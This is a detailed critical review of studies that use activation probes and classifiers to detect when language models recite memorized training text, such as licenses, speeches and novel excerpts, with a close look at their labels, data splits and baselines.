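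Independent work makes it more plausible that neurons can distinguish recitation from other predictions. In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) found distinct groups of neurons for memorization and generalization in a GPT-2 model they trained from scratch and a Llama 3.2 model they fine-tuned. They could push a model toward either behavior by changing the values of these neurons, whose roles stayed consistent within and across tasks. Because they used tasks designed for the study, the result doesn't validate neuron 1857 or its labels.

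### Templates and other high-loss passages

Slonski also looked for mistakes by examining 1,000 sequences that the probe classified as memorized even though their average loss was above 2. A token with a loss of 2 has a probability of only about 14%, so a memorized sequence would normally have a lower average loss.

In 79.2% of the cases, most of the sequence was easy for Pythia to predict but a few tokens had a very high loss. These were often templates, such as a standard page that a website reuses for many companies. Suppose Pythia predicts 16 tokens of a 20-token sequence with a loss of 0.05 each, and the other four spell a company name it couldn't have guessed, with a loss of 10 each. The average is then

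(16 × 0.05 + 4 × 10) / 20 = 2.04

Slonski counts such sequences as memorized, which is fair for the whole sequence. But the company name is not a memorized token, so a probe meant to work token by token should give it a low score.

Another 10.6% were calls to action, such as "Click here to", and 7.4% were disclaimers. Slonski considers these real errors and suspects they occurred because such texts have very similar wording. The remaining 2.8% had no clear explanation.

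Slonski also checked the neurons that separate memorized from novel text, and they classified all these sequences as memorized too. Slonski concludes that the probes aren't at fault. That may be right, but because the neurons and probes agree, these errors would count as correct answers in the 99.9% figure. And because Slonski selected the sequences for their high loss, they can't show how often the probe flags text like "Thank you very much" that is easy to predict but not memorized.

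Slonski looked for memorized text the probes had missed by examining sequences with an average loss below 1 that the probes had classified as neither memorized nor repeated. All of them seemed to have some other known explanation for their low loss. This is reassuring, but it is hard to tell how much, because a reader who wants to explain why a sentence is predictable can usually find a reason.

### Adding the loss to the label

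Slonski then trained new probes to predict a number between 0 and 1 instead of a class. Novel tokens got a label of 0. For memorized tokens, the label depended on the loss:

label = (1 − min(loss, 2) / 2)²

A loss of 0 gives a label of 1, a loss of 1 gives 0.25, and a loss of 2 or more gives 0. Slonski describes a partly memorized passage in which the model gives "provide" a probability of 80% and "supply" 10%. If the next word is "provide", the loss is about 0.22 and the label is about 0.79.

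The new probe is better at avoiding the high-loss cases. The average score fell from 0.91 to 0.27 on the tokens that the first probe had misclassified, but only from 0.94 to 0.82 on correctly classified memorized tokens.

However, the new label partly relies on loss again, which Slonski had used activations to avoid. The probe can't learn the actual loss, because that depends on the next token, which the model hasn't yet received. It can only learn how likely the model's prediction is to be right, which is close to a measure of confidence. This helps with a company name in a template, where Pythia's confidence is low, but much less with "Click here to", where its confidence may be quite high.

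### Memorized text and text repeated from the prompt

A model can predict a sentence with certainty because it has stored the sentence or because the sentence has already appeared in the prompt. Slonski trained a second set of probes to detect this kind of repetition, using the same method, and tested how both sets responded when other text came first. The tests used the first 20 scored tokens of each speech. The average memorization scores were:

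| Speech and context | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel, alone | 53.9 | 32.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Novel, after five novel speeches | 44.8 | 20.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Novel, after five memorized speeches | 87.5 | 71.3 | 52.0 | 25.1 |
| Memorized, alone | 64.2 | 79.9 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Memorized, in the middle of a book | 58.0 | 66.7 | 90.2 | 89.9 |
| Memorized, after five copies reworded with synonyms | 61.3 | 32.8 | 50.4 | 47.2 |
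| Memorized, after five exact copies | 60.4 | 9.6 | 37.6 | 40.8 |

When a novel speech followed five memorized ones, its score rose to 52 at layer 9, although Pythia's predictions hardly changed. The score typically dropped to zero after the first 20 scored tokens. The probe therefore responds partly to whether the surrounding text is familiar. If a page quotes several famous passages and then continues with original writing, the first sentence or two of the new text could be wrongly flagged as memorized.

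The reverse problem appeared when Slonski inserted a period after every word in a memorized text. Pythia became much worse at predicting the next word, but the probe still identified the text as memorized. In one case, the model predicted "blood" with certainty after "tears and", but with the periods added, it gave "blood" and "sweat" about 50% each. A high probe score can therefore mean that the model has recognized the passage, even if it won't predict the next word correctly.

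After five exact copies of a memorized speech in the prompt, the memorization probe's final-layer score for the speech fell from 98.6 to 40.8, while the repetition probe's score rose from 2.5 to 100. Slonski describes repetition and memory as competing, with the model tending to repeat the prompt rather than use its memory. If so, the lower memorization score is correct, because the model is predicting the words from the prompt.

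The probe scores alone don't establish that two mechanisms compete inside the model. Slonski included repeated text among the samples labeled as not memorized, so the search favored neurons that respond differently to repeated and memorized text. A probe trained on such a neuron's labels should give lower scores to repeated text whether or not the mechanisms compete.

The reworded copies provide better evidence. Including them in the prompt raised Pythia's loss on the original speech from 0.15 to 0.92. The model still had the speech stored in its weights, but the altered versions lowered the probability it gave to the real words. When Slonski also reworded the speech itself with synonyms, the final-layer memorization score fell to 4.2, as it should for a probe that detects word-for-word recitation.

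Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, used better controls to test whether probes can tell if a model recalled a name from memory or read it in context. They took names from Wikipedia passages and tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters. If a model could produce a name without seeing the passage, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. Otherwise, they left it in, so the model had to read it. Probes on the residual stream reached an F1 score of up to 0.96, averaged over the two classes.

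They kept all examples from one article in either the training set or the test set. They also trained classifiers on the text alone, which reached F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.67. Differences in wording therefore helped somewhat, but couldn't account for the probes' full performance. Slonski's large test set would have benefited from a similar baseline to show how well vocabulary alone separates a license from a random web page.

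In this design, the model had memorized all the recalled names and none of the copied ones, so a probe could succeed just by detecting familiar names. Brink and colleagues tested for this with questions that a model could answer either from memory or from a passage in the prompt. A familiarity detector would have classified these answers as recalled, but the probe classified 87.1% as read from the passage. This fits Slonski's view that models use the prompt rather than memory when both are available, although recalling a name takes much less memorization than reciting a speech.

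The linear probe also held up better than the two-layer one. When Brink and colleagues placed the correct answer in an unrelated passage, the linear probe scored 0.724, while the two-layer probe fell to 0.541, close to chance. They suggest the two-layer probe had learned shortcuts, such as noticing a repeated name. Slonski's near-perfect result on the curated set came from a two-layer probe, so it would be useful to run the same test with a linear one.

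Experiments that change activations also point to a preference for copying. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) added vectors to the activations of three models to switch them between recalling from memory and copying from context. Intervening at various places in the input could make a model copy, but getting it to recall again was more fragile and depended on intervening at particular tokens.

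### Memorization and certainty

Repetition is one case of a wider problem. A model's predictions usually have high confidence when it recites memorized text. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) measured this inside several models, including Pythia, by converting the residual stream at each layer into next-token probabilities. In later layers, but well before the final one, memorized tokens often had a probability more than 0.5 higher than other tokens. Any probe on those layers could therefore find many memorized tokens by detecting high confidence.

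Slonski found that entry 1668 of Pythia 1B's residual stream seems to track how certain the model is of the next token. From layer 4 onward, its value is unusually large, and it is lower when the model is more certain. At layer 13, its correlation with the probability of the model's top choice was about −0.7, so a straight-line fit on this one entry, out of 2,048, accounts for about half of the variation in that probability. When the value fell below 40, the probability was usually very high. Both memorized and repeated tokens had low values.

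Activation 1668 could also help the model favor frequent tokens. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied entries of the last layer's output that are extreme on most inputs. In Pythia 12B they found 36 among 5,120. Setting these to zero raised the number of distinct tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116 and lowered its accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%. When they kept only these 36, the model mostly predicted very common words such as "the" and "a". They conclude that most of the models they tested use such entries to favor frequent tokens.

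If activation 1668 works this way, it might be high when Pythia defaults to common words and low when Pythia predicts something more specific. This reading is hard to separate from Slonski's, because Stolfo and colleagues found that another Pythia model's predictions are closer to overall word frequencies when they are less certain. But Macocco and colleagues didn't test Pythia 1B, and most of the extreme entries they found in the last layer weren't extreme in earlier layers, whereas 1668 stands out from layer 4 onward. Slonski's reading is the simpler one for now.

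Language models also have neurons that adjust confidence without changing which word is most likely. Stolfo and colleagues call them entropy neurons and found them in several models, including Pythia 1B. These neurons add to the residual stream in directions that have almost no direct effect on the output. The addition makes the vector longer, so the final normalization shrinks its other components and the probabilities become more even.

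Stolfo and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small by feeding it the same 100 tokens twice in a row. During the second copy, they stopped one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its average during the first. The entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely they are spread over possible next tokens, fell by up to 70%. The neuron had been lowering the model's confidence in the repeated text. Such neurons could affect a probe on the final layer, but they can't explain Slonski's results at layers 3 to 10, because the ones Stolfo and colleagues studied are all in the last layer.

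Two of Slonski's stress tests suggest that the memorization probe measures more than certainty. Five exact copies of a speech make its words extremely predictable, yet they lowered the memorization score. Five memorized speeches raised the score of a novel one but left the model's predictions largely unchanged. If the probe measured only certainty, the score should have risen in the first test and barely changed in the second. Slonski also subtracted the probes' directions from Pythia's activations. This raised the loss on memorized texts to the level of novel ones and barely affected the loss on novel texts.

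The errors on calls to action, however, suggest that the probe detects the model's certainty, since these phrases are predictable without being memorized. A more direct test would compare memorized tokens with novel tokens of equal loss, taken from texts that weren't used to choose the neuron. If the probe could still separate them, certainty couldn't explain the result.

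## Book passages: predicting copying before the model writes

A text classifier, which uses the text but not the model's activations, is an obvious alternative to a probe. *Preventing Memorized Completions Through White-Box Filtering* (Patel and Wang, 2024) compared how well the two detect a language model regurgitating its training data. The probes outperformed the text classifiers in a wide range of generalization settings and needed fewer training examples and parameters. Patel and Wang also built a filter that discards a flagged output and samples another (rejection sampling), and they report that it effectively reduces memorized completions.

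A text classifier can recognize kinds of text, but it has no information about which passages a particular model has stored. If probes outperform text classifiers when the test data change, the activations probably contain information that the wording alone doesn't. The size of the probes' advantage depends on how strong the text classifiers were.

A filter that rejects outputs can act only after the model has written something. In *ISACL*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tried to predict copying earlier, from the prompt alone.

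### From an excerpt to a prediction

When a model receives a prompt, it computes activations for all the prompt's tokens before it starts to write. Zhang and colleagues gave each model an excerpt from a novel, took the final layer's activation at every token and averaged these into one vector, *h*. A small network then predicted from *h* whether the model's continuation would overlap heavily with the real one:

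score = down(up(h) × SiLU(gate(h))), where SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z)

Here "up" and "gate" are linear maps that each turn *h* into 256 numbers. The network applies SiLU to each number from "gate" and multiplies the result by the matching number from "up", so one pattern in the activations can strengthen or switch off another. "Down" combines the 256 products into a single score. An activation in Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 numbers, so "up" and "gate" together have about 4.2 million weights. A network this large could easily store the right answer for every excerpt in its training set.

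For Llama 3.1 70B, the prediction took 0.13 seconds per excerpt, compared with 1.68 seconds for writing the continuation and checking it against the book. Predicting copying before the model writes is also useful because the risk is concentrated early in the generated text, according to *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which tests a method for reducing copying. *I've Decided to Leak* reports a related result for copying from context rather than from memory. Its linear probes predicted before generation whether a model would reveal its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives it in advance. Their AUC was at least 0.9, even on new system prompts and new attacks.

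If the model samples its words, no prediction from the prompt can be perfect. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports that Llama 1 30B completes a well-known sentence from *The Great Gatsby* word for word in about 35% of attempts. The prompt's activations are the same in every attempt, so a classifier does best by always predicting "not copied", which is wrong about 35% of the time. A prediction from the prompt also covers the whole continuation, so it can't show which tokens the model copies.

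### Rouge-L and quantile labels

To label the excerpts, Zhang and colleagues let the model continue each one and compared the result with the book using Rouge-L. This score depends on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the book has "the old man walked slowly down to the river" and the model writes "the man walked down to the sea". The longest common subsequence is "the man walked down to the", which has six words. Then

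precision = 6 / 7 ≈ 0.86 (the share of the model's words that match)

recall = 6 / 9 ≈ 0.67 (the share of the book's words that match)

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.75

Rouge-L tolerates a skipped word or a changed spelling, so it finds recitations that an exact-match extraction test would miss. But the example shows that a score of 0.75 doesn't prove recitation, at least for short texts. Even unrelated passages share a few words such as "the" and "and" in the same order.

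Zhang and colleagues ranked the excerpts by score, labeled the top 10% as leaks and the bottom 10% as safe, and discarded the middle 80%, rather than setting a fixed score above which a continuation counts as copied. They repeated the experiment with the top and bottom 20%, and again with 30%. The two classes are the same size, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

### Why accuracy falls as the classes widen

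The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent. The last two columns are estimates of its accuracy on only the excerpts that each wider cut adds.

| Model | Top and bottom 10% | 20% | 30% | Excerpts added at 20% | Excerpts added at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 97.96 | 79.58 | 70.75 | 61 | 53 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 91.75 | 83.52 | 79.46 | 75 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.53 | 78.05 | 73.73 | 65 | 65 |
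| Llama 2 13B | 91.75 | 82.46 | 78.83 | 73 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.00 | 94.55 | 91.88 | 89 | 87 |

Half of the excerpts in the 20% version are also in the 10% version. If the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B still gets 91.53% of that half right, its overall accuracy of 78.05% implies an accuracy of 2 × 78.05 − 91.53, or about 65%, on the other half. This estimate is rough because each version has its own classifier and random test set. But the 20% version also has more training examples, which should raise accuracy, so the drop almost certainly comes from the added excerpts. Their scores are closer to the middle, where a "leak" and a "safe" continuation may differ by only a few words.

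Leaving out ambiguous cases is reasonable in training, where it gives cleaner labels, but it makes the test easier than real use, since users don't avoid ambiguous prompts. A classifier for Llama 3.1 8B that had to sort all excerpts into an upper and a lower half would probably be right 64% to 70% of the time. The lower figure assumes that it guesses on the missing 40%, and the higher figure assumes that it does as well on those as on the other added excerpts.

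The perfect score for Llama 3.1 70B also comes from few examples. The classifier's published accuracies for this model match whole numbers of correct answers out of 202 at the 20% cut and 308 at the 30% cut, which suggests a test set of about 100 excerpts at the 10% cut. As with Slonski's curated texts, a classifier with a perfect score on so few examples could still have a true error rate of about 3%.

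As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues asked each language model whether its next sentence was likely to reproduce a literary work. The answers were never more than 65% accurate. This baseline is weak because the models weren't trained on the labels. A text classifier trained on the same excerpts, the kind of baseline Patel and Wang used, would be a much better test of whether the activations add information beyond the text itself.

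They also gave the classifier the real continuation, retrieved from a database and converted into a vector. Accuracy at the 30% cut rose from 73.73% to 77.11% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.88% to 94.48% for the 70B model. The database contained the continuation of every excerpt in the dataset, so retrieval never failed. In practice, the gain would be limited to books in the database.

### The top tenth of a model that rarely copies

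Some excerpts always land in the top 10%, even if the model recites nothing. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to estimate how often it does recite. The benchmark covers 16 of the same novels, and the ISACL prompts follow its pattern. Chen and colleagues gave models about 200 words of a novel and compared the output with the next 50. They counted a Rouge-L score above 0.8 as copying, which means that more than 40 words match in order if both texts have 50 words. Llama 3 8B copied in 0.2% of cases and Llama 3 70B in 10.5%.

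If Llama 3.1 8B copies about as often as its predecessor, 1,000 excerpts would yield about two near-exact copies, but the top tenth, 100 excerpts, would be labeled as leaks. Some of the other 98 may be partial recitations, where the model reproduces a sentence and then departs from the book. Many are probably continuations that happened to share more words with the original. An excerpt full of short, common words might score higher than one full of rare names. The classifier's 91.53% therefore shows that the activations predict word overlap, but not that they predict recitation.

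The labels track copying more closely for the 70B model. At a copying rate of 10.5%, nearly all of the top 10% would be near-exact copies, but only about half of the top 20% and a third of the top 30%. These figures assume that Zhang and colleagues used the base model, as its name in their results suggests, because the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B copied in only 0.2% of cases. They attribute the higher accuracy on larger models to richer internal representations. A simpler explanation is that the labels for larger models more often separate recited passages from invented ones, which are easier to tell apart than two invented passages.

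The wording of the prompt also affects the labels. Zhang and colleagues tested three wordings on Llama 3.1 70B, and accuracy at the 30% cut was 85.24%, 67.55% and 62.54%. The first asks the model to continue the passage based on the text of a famous work. The second asks for a continuation in the *style* of the work, which encourages the model to invent text. The second and third also ask for at least 100 words, and extra words can lower the score even when the recitation is perfect. If a model recites a 50-word reference perfectly and then writes 50 more words, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.5, so its F-score is only 0.67.

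### Excerpts from the same book in training and testing

Zhang and colleagues randomly split the excerpts into training and test sets. They list only 20 titles, so nearly every book in the test set must also have been in the training set. The classifier could then learn which books the model tends to copy and ignore everything else about a passage.

Suppose a model copies 90 of 100 excerpts from *Harry Potter* and 10 of 100 from *Dune*. A classifier that labels every *Harry Potter* excerpt "copied" and every *Dune* excerpt "not copied" is right 90% of the time, even though it can't distinguish the excerpts the model copies from the others in the same book.

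Real differences between books can be even larger. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tested Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and 50-token continuations. About 75% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* could be extracted with a probability of at least 10% per attempt, compared with 0.3% of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The model had also memorized almost all of *1984*, but very little of most books. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues found that they could extract a larger share of more popular books from Llama 3 70B models. *Harry Potter* and *1984* are both on the ISACL list. Keeping only the highest and lowest scores probably makes the problem worse, because the top tenth will come mostly from the few books the model has memorized most.

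The list also includes the first *Harry Potter* novel twice, as *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and under its British title, *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. The editions differ mainly in small details like "Mom" and "Mum". If a passage from one edition is in the training set and the same passage from the other is in the test set, the classifier is tested on nearly the same example it trained on. Even splitting by title would not prevent this, so a researcher would have to group the excerpts by work.

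Zhang and colleagues argue that the perfect score isn't due to overfitting, because they got similar results over repeated random splits. Repetition rules out one lucky split, but every random split still puts excerpts from the same books in both the training and test sets. A simple check would be to predict each test excerpt's label from its book alone, using the share of leaks among that book's training excerpts. If this did nearly as well as the classifier, the activations would have added little.

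For Llama 3.1 70B at the 20% cut, the classifier's accuracy was 94.55% with the average activation over all tokens, but 66.83% with only the last token's activation. This gap fits the idea that the classifier recognizes books, because a sign that the model is about to recite should be present at the last token. The average is better suited to identifying a novel, since it combines traces of every name and phrase in the excerpt.

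Another explanation is that a model that has memorized a passage will also predict most of the *excerpt* confidently, and the average could reflect this confidence across the excerpt, while the last token shows it for only one word. This confidence would be a real sign of memorization, but it could also be detected from the loss on the excerpt, without a probe. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that similarities to existing works are spread throughout the text.

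Their experiment on looser copying gives a further hint. They asked Llama 3.1 70B for original stories and tried to predict whether these would borrow characters and events from a known novel. Without retrieved references, accuracy was between 47% and 53%, no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues' version of this task has about five excerpts per novel, compared with 47 in the word-for-word version. If the ISACL data were similar, the classifier had much less opportunity to learn each book. The tasks also differ in other ways, including the smaller dataset, so this is only weak evidence.

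### Differences between layers

The choice of layer made little difference to accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, but deeper layers gave significantly higher accuracy for the 70B model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small models represent the relevant patterns across all their layers, while large ones capture subtler textual similarities in their deeper layers.

The result could also come from the labels. If overlap in the 8B model depends mostly on vocabulary and style, early layers should be enough to predict it, just as Slonski's early-layer probes responded to the kind of text. Real recitation is more common in the 70B model. In the Pythia models that Dentan and colleagues studied, recalled passages depended mostly on the highest layers. Training the 8B classifier only on passages the model demonstrably recites could separate the two explanations, although there may be too few such passages.

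### Books published after the model's training

Zhang and colleagues also collected excerpts from books published in 2025. Llama 3.1 70B has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, so it can't have memorized them. Its continuations of these excerpts had an average Rouge-L score of 0.11. More than 90% scored below 0.15, and none scored above 0.20.

This is a useful measure of ordinary overlap. When both texts have 50 words, a score of 0.11 means only five or six words match in order. Scores far above 0.20 on older novels are therefore hard to explain without memorization. A fixed cut-off based on the new books would make a better label than a rank, because under the top-10% rule a tenth of the 2025 excerpts would count as leaks even though the model had copied none of them.

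The test doesn't provide a false-alarm rate, because Zhang and colleagues measured only the model's continuations and didn't run the classifier on the new excerpts. They explain that there were too few high scores to form a positive class for training. But a false-alarm rate is the share of safe excerpts that a classifier flags, so measuring it requires no positive class or new training. All of the new excerpts were safe, so running the existing classifier on them would have given the rate.

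*Anchored Decoding* uses another source of unfamiliar fiction, story prompts posted on Reddit in 2024 and 2025. It includes them because its other two sets, excerpts from copyrighted books and prompts for biographies, differ in style as well as in what Llama 3.1 70B is likely to have memorized. The Reddit prompts could also be used to measure false alarms, but a classifier that had only learned to recognize *Harry Potter* would also have a low false alarm rate on either kind of new text. Passages from *Harry Potter* that the model fails to recite would be a harder test, since such a classifier would wrongly flag them all.

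## Testing probes on memorized texts they have never seen

Zhang and colleagues tested their classifier on excerpts from the same books as its training examples. Rupa and Andy ran a harder test in a study first released in May 2026. They trained a probe on a few memorized texts and checked whether it could recognize a memorized text it had not been trained on. They repeated this on models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

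The test needs several memorized texts because a probe trained on only one will almost certainly succeed, even if it doesn't detect memorization. Suppose the memorized text is the opening of the MIT software license, "Permission is hereby granted", and the control is a paraphrase. A researcher can get many activations from these two texts by putting different sentences in front of each. But the memorized examples all end in one phrase and the controls all end in another. Some direction in the activations will separate the two endings, even when the sentences in front are new, so the probe would do just as well if the model had memorized neither text.

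### Leaving out one text at a time

Rupa and Andy started with nine candidate texts for Pythia 70M and kept the eight with an average loss below 2: the MIT, Apache, GPL and BSD software licenses, a Creative Commons notice, the "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text, and two standard lines of Python code. They dropped a Wikipedia passage about Python, which had a loss of 3.75.

Slonski treated sequences with a loss above 2 as possible mistakes by the probe, which is a lenient limit. The BSD license was just under the limit, at 1.987. The GPL header had the lowest loss, 0.467, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 63% per token. Even a loss that low doesn't guarantee that the model can recite the header to the end.

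Each text had a control, which was a paraphrase in the same style, and a second paraphrase for a baseline. Rupa and Andy put each of 24 neutral openings in front of every version, ran the model, and recorded the residual stream at the final token at every depth, from depth 0 (the token's vector before the first layer) to depth 6 (the output of the last layer). Then they held out one text and its control, trained a linear probe at each depth on the other seven pairs (7 × 2 × 24 = 336 activations), and tested it on the held-out pair (48 activations). They repeated this for all eight texts and averaged the accuracies.

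A probe could still succeed for a reason that has nothing to do with memorization, since any two sets of texts may differ consistently in their wording. To measure this, Rupa and Andy ran the same procedure on the two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorized. They then defined the memorization-specific gap as

gap = accuracy on memorized texts vs. paraphrases − accuracy on paraphrases vs. other paraphrases

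where both accuracies come from held-out texts. The results for Pythia 70M were:

| Depth | Memorized vs. paraphrase | Paraphrase vs. paraphrase | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.533 | 0.116 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.568 | 0.307 |
| 3 | 0.794 | 0.503 | 0.291 |
| 4 | 0.924 | 0.494 | 0.430 |
| 5 | 0.891 | 0.488 | 0.403 |
| 6 | 0.992 | 0.455 | 0.537 |

At depth 6, the gap is 0.992 − 0.455 = 0.537. The average over the six layers, leaving out depth 0, is 0.347.

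An accuracy of 0.992 means about three mistakes in 384 classifications, one on the GPL header and two on the Creative Commons notice. But the 24 versions of each text are nearly identical, so it is safer to count this as eight successes out of eight. A probe with an even chance of getting each text right would get all eight right about once in 256 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The gap slightly overstates the probe's advantage, because the baseline happened to fall below 0.5 at this depth. Measured from 0.5, the advantage would be 0.492.

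The baseline compares two sets of paraphrases, so it also can't reveal what all paraphrases have in common. For example, both paraphrases of a license have to avoid its stock phrases. The second paraphrase of the MIT license begins "Authorization is hereby withheld, universally and permanently", which is the opposite of what the license says and not something a lawyer is likely to write. The gap therefore includes any consistent difference between standard and artificial texts, whether or not the model has memorized the standard ones.

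### Larger models and a missing line of code

The signal appeared in every model that Rupa and Andy tested. The table gives the average gap and where in the network the gap was largest, as a fraction of depth. For Pythia, they used the same seven texts for every model size.

| Model | Texts | Average gap | Position of largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 7 | 0.323 | 0.67 |
| Pythia 160M | 7 | 0.278 | 0.92 |
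| Pythia 410M | 7 | 0.334 | 0.38 |
| Pythia 1B | 7 | 0.274 | 0.69 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7 | 0.191 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 0.297 | 0.34 |

The gap doesn't grow with the size of the model, which isn't surprising, since even a very small model predicts these texts well. The layer with the largest gap follows no obvious pattern, which is more of a problem. A researcher would have to search for the best layer in each new model, and choosing it by its score on the test texts would inflate that score. In Pythia 1B, the largest gap is at layer 11 of 16, close to the layer where Slonski found the neuron that supplied the labels.

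The depth with the largest gap can also change with the choice of texts. The Pythia 70M results here use seven texts instead of eight because Rupa and Andy dropped the Python "shebang", a standard first line of a script, whose paraphrase was too predictable to serve as a control. With the shebang included, the gap is largest in the last layer, depth 6, at 0.537. Without it, the gap at depth 6 falls to 0.241, and the largest gap is 0.643 at depth 4.

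Retraining the probe with five random seeds changed the gap by less than 0.001. As Rupa and Andy point out, this shows only that the fitting procedure reaches the same solution each time. The uncertainty comes from the small number of texts (five to eight), which new seeds don't increase.

### Thirty documents from the Pile

Rupa and Andy also built a larger set from Pythia's own training data. They sampled 4,000 documents from the Pile, ran Pythia 70M over the real text of each, and scored each document by how often the model's top choice was the correct next token in the continuation. They used this score instead of the loss because simple boilerplate has a low loss whether or not the model has stored it. The 30 documents with the highest scores became the memorized class. The controls came from the low end of the ranking and from the same parts of the Pile in the same proportions. On average,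 the model's top choice was right for 98.0% of tokens in the memorized documents and 35.3% in the controls.

The gap peaked at 0.413 at depth 3, and it stayed between 0.362 and 0.459 whichever document they left out. This result deserves more weight than the license and paraphrase results because Pythia trained on both classes, so the probe can't have succeeded by detecting whether a text was in the training data, and because the control texts weren't written specially for the experiment.

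However, 28 of the 30 memorized documents came from GitHub and the other two from PubMed Central, a medical archive. Many files on GitHub open with the same few license headers. If several of the 28 did, the probe would have trained on near-copies of the held-out document. Holding out a document then doesn't help much, just as splitting *Harry Potter* by title doesn't separate the British and American editions. As in the book experiment, leaving out the middle of the ranking also makes the task easier.

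### What an untrained network can do

Rupa and Andy tested an untrained copy of Pythia 70M, which has random weights and so has memorized nothing. Its average gap on the seven texts was 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained model. Nearly three-fifths of the average gap can therefore arise without training the language model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains how this can happen. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. One of the paper's own experiments trained probes on BERT, an older language model, to distinguish positive from negative film reviews. The probes clearly beat guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The words of a review reveal a lot about its tone, and a probe can detect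 those words in the activations even when the layers have random weights.

The same probably applies to licenses and their paraphrases. If the originals share words that the paraphrases avoid, a probe can use those words to tell the two apart even in an untrained network, and the paraphrase baseline won't correct for it.

Rupa and Andy answer that the gaps occur at different depths in the two networks. In the untrained network, the gap is largest at depth 1 (0.327) and falls to −0.042 by depth 6. In the trained network, it is 0.643 at depth 4 and still 0.241 at depth 6. They therefore base their claims on the deeper layers.

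The comparison with a random network helps, but it isn't conclusive, because random layers gradually scramble information about words, while training may lead a network to preserve it. The trained model could keep its gap at depth 6 only because it preserves information about words through more layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends comparing a result with many random networks, using the same p-value formula that Cooper and colleagues use for extraction. The smallest p-value this formula can give is 1/2 with one random network and about 0.01 with 100.

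The paper also tested a stricter version on Pythia 160M, keeping the model's trained word vectors and randomizing only the layers above them. Probes had to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. A probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and a probe on the last random layer still explained about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the random layers, so this comparison can confirm a finding as well as undermine it. It would be useful in the memorization test too, because trained word vectors might already separate legal phrases from their paraphrases.

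### Matching the words

A more direct way to rule out vocabulary as the explanation is to use the same words in both classes. Rupa and Andy built 12 memorized and control continuations that shared a prefix and had matching token distributions. Held-out accuracy ranged from 0.59 to 0.73 across the layers of Pythia 70M, which is above chance but far below the 0.992 in the main experiment. With so few texts, luck can easily shift the accuracy by 0.1. Some signal seems to remain when the vocabulary is the same, but it is much weaker, and most of the near-perfect scores may depend on wording.

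To test whether the probe was responding to legal language in general, they also applied the probe from layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium, where the gap was largest, to 19 legal passages that the model had not memorized. It classified 14.9% of them as memorized, while a probe on the word vectors classified 93.9% as memorized. This difference agrees with Slonski's finding that early layers respond to the kind of text and later ones to something more specific.

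The seven texts for GPT-2 Medium are licenses, code, website boilerplate and pseudo-Latin. At layer 21, the probe's accuracy on held-out texts was 0.917 for the licenses and 1.000 for the other three kinds, while the paraphrase baseline was between 0.500 and 0.521. The pseudo-Latin result is the most striking, because the probe's training texts were English and code and contained almost none of the words in "Lorem ipsum".

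But four of the seven texts are licenses, so each of the other three scores comes from a single text. These scores also seem to depend on details of the analysis. The first version of the study reported chance scores of 0.50 for both code and pseudo-Latin, and concluded that the signal was specific to certain kinds of text.

Rupa and Andy ran the cleanest control for wording, using a model with about 810,000 parameters that they trained themselves. The model learned fixed continuations for nine prefixes, and they used nine other prefixes as controls. A probe tested on held-out prefixes was 100% accurate at the last two depths. They then trained a second network on all 18 prefixes with a new random continuation each time, so it had no fixed continuations to store. The probe's accuracy at the same two depths was 58.9% and 53.3%.

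Both networks had trained on the prefixes, and the probe was tested on the same words in each, so wording can't explain the difference. This is close to the ideal experiment of retraining a model without the memorized passages. Repeating it would take a lot of compute with a large model, but probably not with Pythia 70M.

### Memory or confidence

Even though the words were identical, the probe on the tiny model may have detected how predictable the continuation was rather than whether the text was memorized. The tiny model could predict with certainty what followed a memorized prefix, but the network with random continuations could not.

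The same problem affects the larger models. Rupa and Andy selected memorized texts for their low loss and, in the seven-text set for Pythia 70M, required a loss above 3 for the controls. In the Pile set, the model's top choice was right almost three times as often for one class as for the other. A probe that only measured how predictable the text was would do well in both cases, and also on pseudo-Latin and the unmemorized legal passages.

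The GPT-2 Medium probe classified a set of control code snippets as memorized. Several had losses between 1.12 and 1.41, low enough to pass the study's own test for memorized text, so Rupa and Andy count this as correct detection. They may be right, but code is often predictable without being memorized, and a confidence detector would have classified the snippets the same way.

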